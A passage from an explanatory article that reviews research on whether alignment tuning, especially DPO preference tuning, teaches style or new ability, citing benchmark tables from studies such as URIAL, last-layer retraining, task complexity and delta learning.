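Lin and colleagues then tried to make a base model act as an assistant without further training. Their prompt, called URIAL, consists of general instructions and three sample questions with answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

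| Base model | Base with a plain prompt | Base with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The two stronger base models did slightly better with the prompt than with their developers' own training. Training had made some answers worse. For example, Mistral Instruct wrongly said that Facebook had not changed its corporate name, while the base model with the prompt answered correctly.

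A prompt with three examples can't contain much knowledge, so the base models must already have had most of the knowledge used in these answers. But the ratings came from AI judges, which tend to give high ratings to the kind of answer the prompt demonstrates. The researchers had modeled their examples on the answers of ChatGPT and similar assistants, with an engaging opening, a detailed list and a closing summary. So the prompt showed the base models a style that other developers had already developed, partly through preference tuning.

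The open models were also weaker than OpenAI's at programming and mathematics, with or without tuning. Lin and colleagues say training may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents, which act over many steps.

Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 Chat's long answers with the base model's shorter ones. They also asked whether aligned models give information that base models can't. They prompted base models with example answers and rough hints about what the answer should contain. The base models' answers were as similar to an aligned model's answers as the aligned model's answers were to each other. They saw this as further support for the hypothesis. But the hints helped the base models choose what to include, which is part of answering well.

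### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to separate style from substance is to limit which part of the model can change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, retrained only the last layer of Llama 2. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and the last layer, W, turns that list into a score for every possible next token:

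scores = W × h

The researchers adjusted only W, the last layer, to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama 2 Chat, as measured by KL divergence. This layer can make some words more likely and others less likely, but it can't change how the earlier layers process the text. The researchers call what it learns superficial knowledge.

| Test | 7B base | 7B, new last layer | 7B Chat | 13B base | 13B, new last layer | 13B Chat |
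|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 4% | 14% | 23% | 7% | 23% | 32% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new last layer alone made the models as safe as the chat models on this test, and it did equally well on a test of toxic language. In mathematics, it gave the models a little over half of the improvement that full alignment did. In truthfulness, it gave the 7B model 94 percent of the improvement and the 13B model 67 percent, so the larger model accounted for almost all of the gap between the new last layer and full alignment.

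Even with the new last layer, the base model got one of the mathematics problems wrong. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The original base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and correctly calculated $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the right answer, $694. When given the chat model's solution up to that total, the base model's first choice for the next digit was 8, where the chat model had put 6. A count of changed tokens gives that digit the same weight as a stylistic word such as "Thank".

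The example also makes style harder to define. Working step by step is a way of laying out an answer, but it also got the model most of the way to a correct solution. If we count it as style, then style can raise test scores; otherwise, the last layer learned more than style. That layer is also sizable, with about 131 million weights in the 7B model.

This experiment also compares a base model with one that had been through both SFT and RLHF. It suggests that much of what Llama 2 learned about safety from the two stages was shallow, but it doesn't show which stage that learning came from.

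### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a paper from February, trace much of the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They suggest measuring how much information it takes to make a model good at a task. Their central definition is

task complexity at score δ = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task

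A program written from scratch to answer 90 percent of school math word problems correctly would have to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would probably be very long. If the program can use a language model's weights without counting them toward its length, it might need only a short prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

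In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks of practical interest are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. The length of any such program is an upper limit on the task's complexity. The programs contained a compressed prompt, compressed fine-tuning examples, or a small set of added weights.

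Very short programs were enough to raise accuracy substantially. On their own, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

People often confuse what a model can be made to do with how hard that is to achieve. The method measures the first by the best score any program reaches and the second by the length of the program. For Olmo 3 7B, pretraining made a good GSM8K score possible, and post-training made it easy to reach. The best score was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent after pretraining, but reaching 67.6 percent took a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes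 made little difference to the score.

But post-training also raised SmolLM3 3B's best score, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval, the test of exact instructions. Either post-training taught the model something new, or the researchers missed some good programs for the pretrained version. On GSM8K, the best program they found for that version was about 6 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the model. The researchers also point out a confound: the developers of both models had included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. They tested two other tasks for this reason, but the figures above come from the two affected ones.

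The new definition answers some of the earlier objections. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with more examples, which is expected if each higher score has its own complexity. As for the last-layer experiment, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining the last layer of Olmo 3 7B gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a last layer can reach.

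However, the restated hypothesis is no longer about style, since a short program could contain a tip about arithmetic as easily as a greeting. The researchers also decline to say how short a program has to be to count as superficial. The 625 kilobytes for Olmo 3 7B could hold a novel of about 100,000 words in plain text, which is tiny next to the terabytes used in pretraining but more than tone alone would seem to need. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the change came from preference tuning.

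### What preference tuning adds after SFT

Few studies isolate preference tuning and also ask whether it taught style or something else, but several report test scores for one model just before and after DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), for example, always starts from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and varies only the preference pairs.

They propose that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is as good as its own. Tülu 3's original pairs included answers from much larger models, and GPT-4o judged which answers were better. For one of the replacements, the researchers used no judge and treated every answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as better than the one from Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The last column of the table gives the 1.5B model's own scores.

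| Test | SFT | DPO, original pairs | DPO, small-model pairs | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 66.2 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 41.6 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 80.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 |
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 59.7 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.6 | 30.3 | 29.9 | 15.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.0 |

An 11-point gain on MATH is too large to attribute to a change of tone. The effect on PopQA was much smaller, which fits the part of the hypothesis about knowledge coming from pretraining.

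The small-model pairs hint at where the gains came from. On MATH, the 1.5B model was better than Tülu, so Tülu could have picked up some of its methods. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model was almost 10 points worse than Tülu, yet Tülu still improved by nearly 4 points after learning to prefer the smaller model's answers. Copying can't easily explain that improvement. More likely, training pushed Tülu away from the habits of very weak models, which let it use its own ability more consistently.

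When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers from weaker models, its average over eight tests fell from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO with the same answers, each paired with a worse one, instead raised it to 64.5. Ettinger and colleagues saw the same contrast with Olmo 3. Geng and colleagues also trained Llama to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, which raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preferences instead lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but they suggest that DPO's benefit depends on which answers are preferred, not merely on the extra training.

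In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four versions of Nemotron 8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. In one version both the preferred and rejected solutions were right, in another both were wrong, and in the other two only the preferred or only the rejected solution was right. The starting model scored about 71.1 percent on mathematics tests, and all four versions scored between 71.9 and 73.0 percent, even the one trained to prefer wrong solutions to right ones.

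So the model can't have been learning mainly which answers are correct. Lee and colleagues think it learned from the quality of the reasoning, which correctness doesn't fully capture. That is possible, but if preferring wrong solutions helps too, some of the gain may come from something all four versions share, such as a change in how the model writes out its work. The gains are also only one or two points, so the differences between versions are weak evidence.

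### When preference pairs teach mostly style

Preference tuning can also teach pure style very strongly. Geng and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average hardly changed. The pairs that preferred three headings to two had taught the model to add headings, but set no upper limit.

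In ordinary preference data, style and quality come mixed together. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, an October paper, argue that the mixture is especially bad when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Suppose we try to guess which answer in a pair is the preferred one by looking at a single feature, such as bold type. They show that the best accuracy we can expect is

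accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of preferred answers with the feature − share of rejected answers with it|

If the stronger model uses bold type in 90 percent of its answers and the weaker one in 30 percent, guessing from bold type alone will pick the preferred answer 80 percent of the time. More data from the same two models won't change that. If the preferred and rejected answers each come from many models, the differences in style can partly cancel out.

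One test used 11 formatting features, excluding length, to distinguish preferred from rejected mathematics answers from two pairs of models. Given a random preferred answer and a random rejected one, a simple classifier would rank the preferred one higher 83 percent of the time for one pair of models and essentially every time for the other. DPO can therefore satisfy its objective on such data without learning anything about mathematics.

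The training results were consistent with this. DPO on the original preference data, which had answers from many models and an AI judge, raised the average score of the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B on four tests by 4.8 points. With pairs from just two models, the average changed by −0.1 points. For other starting models, using answers from nine models without a judge worked better than the two-model pairs in three of four cases, but the gains were still well below those from the judged data.

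Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so they haven't shown that style caused the poor results. Their findings also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who got large gains from two-model pairs with both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The two studies used different models, prompts and training settings, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

Training settings can affect whether preference tuning makes a model less accurate. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs to train Instella-MoE, a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialized parts. The model first came out less accurate than its SFT version. The report traces this loss to a mechanism that spreads work evenly among the parts. With the mechanism on, more than half of tokens went to a different first-choice part than before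 DPO, compared with only 5 percent when it was off. The model also kept its reasoning ability with the mechanism off. Without this comparison, someone might have blamed the preference data for the lower accuracy.

### New ability, or the same ability more often?

A large gain in mathematics doesn't prove that preference tuning created a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making a model more likely to do what it already can and extending what it can do. The paper argues that SFT and reinforcement learning can each have either effect. Good demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have done by itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify existing behavior.

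The ideal solution for RLHF and DPO amplifies existing abilities, since it only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. But amplification can look like a new skill. If correct solutions earn 0.1 more reward than wrong ones and β is 0.02, a problem that the starting model solves in 1 percent of attempts will be solved by the ideal model in 60 percent. A user who asks only once would probably say that the model had learned to solve the problem.

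Long RLVR runs have made reasoning models much better at mathematics. These gains may be a good argument that not all post-training is superficial, but they are weak evidence about what preference tuning teaches, especially in a short round of DPO.

Researchers can tell the two possibilities apart by giving a model several attempts at each problem. If DPO only makes existing ability more reliable, the DPO version should succeed in more attempts but solve few problems that the SFT version never solves. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports this comparison for models that write logical reasoning a computer can check. The SFT and DPO versions of its 4-billion-parameter model both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version solved another 25 that the SFT version never solved, and the SFT version solved 8 that the DPO version never solved. The larger models showed the same pattern,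 and DPO made all of them more reliable.

On 180 problems held out from training, DPO raised the share that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in all four attempts from 40.9 to 41.9 percent. The share it solved at least once fell from 71.5 to 69.9 percent. Changes this small could be due to chance, but they show no sign of new ability. The comparison covers one narrow kind of reasoning, so DPO may not work the same way on MATH, where Tülu 3 gained 11 points. Geng and colleagues did not report how many problems were solved only after DPO.

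General knowledge seems to change even less than reasoning. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports scores for OLMo 2 1B after DPO on five existing preference datasets. Its MMLU score was 40.6 after SFT and between 40.2 and 41.8 after DPO. Its score on ARC-Challenge's science questions, which the paper classes as reasoning, rose from 38.1 to as much as 43.6 with Tülu 3's preference data, but only to 38.4 with a dataset about code.
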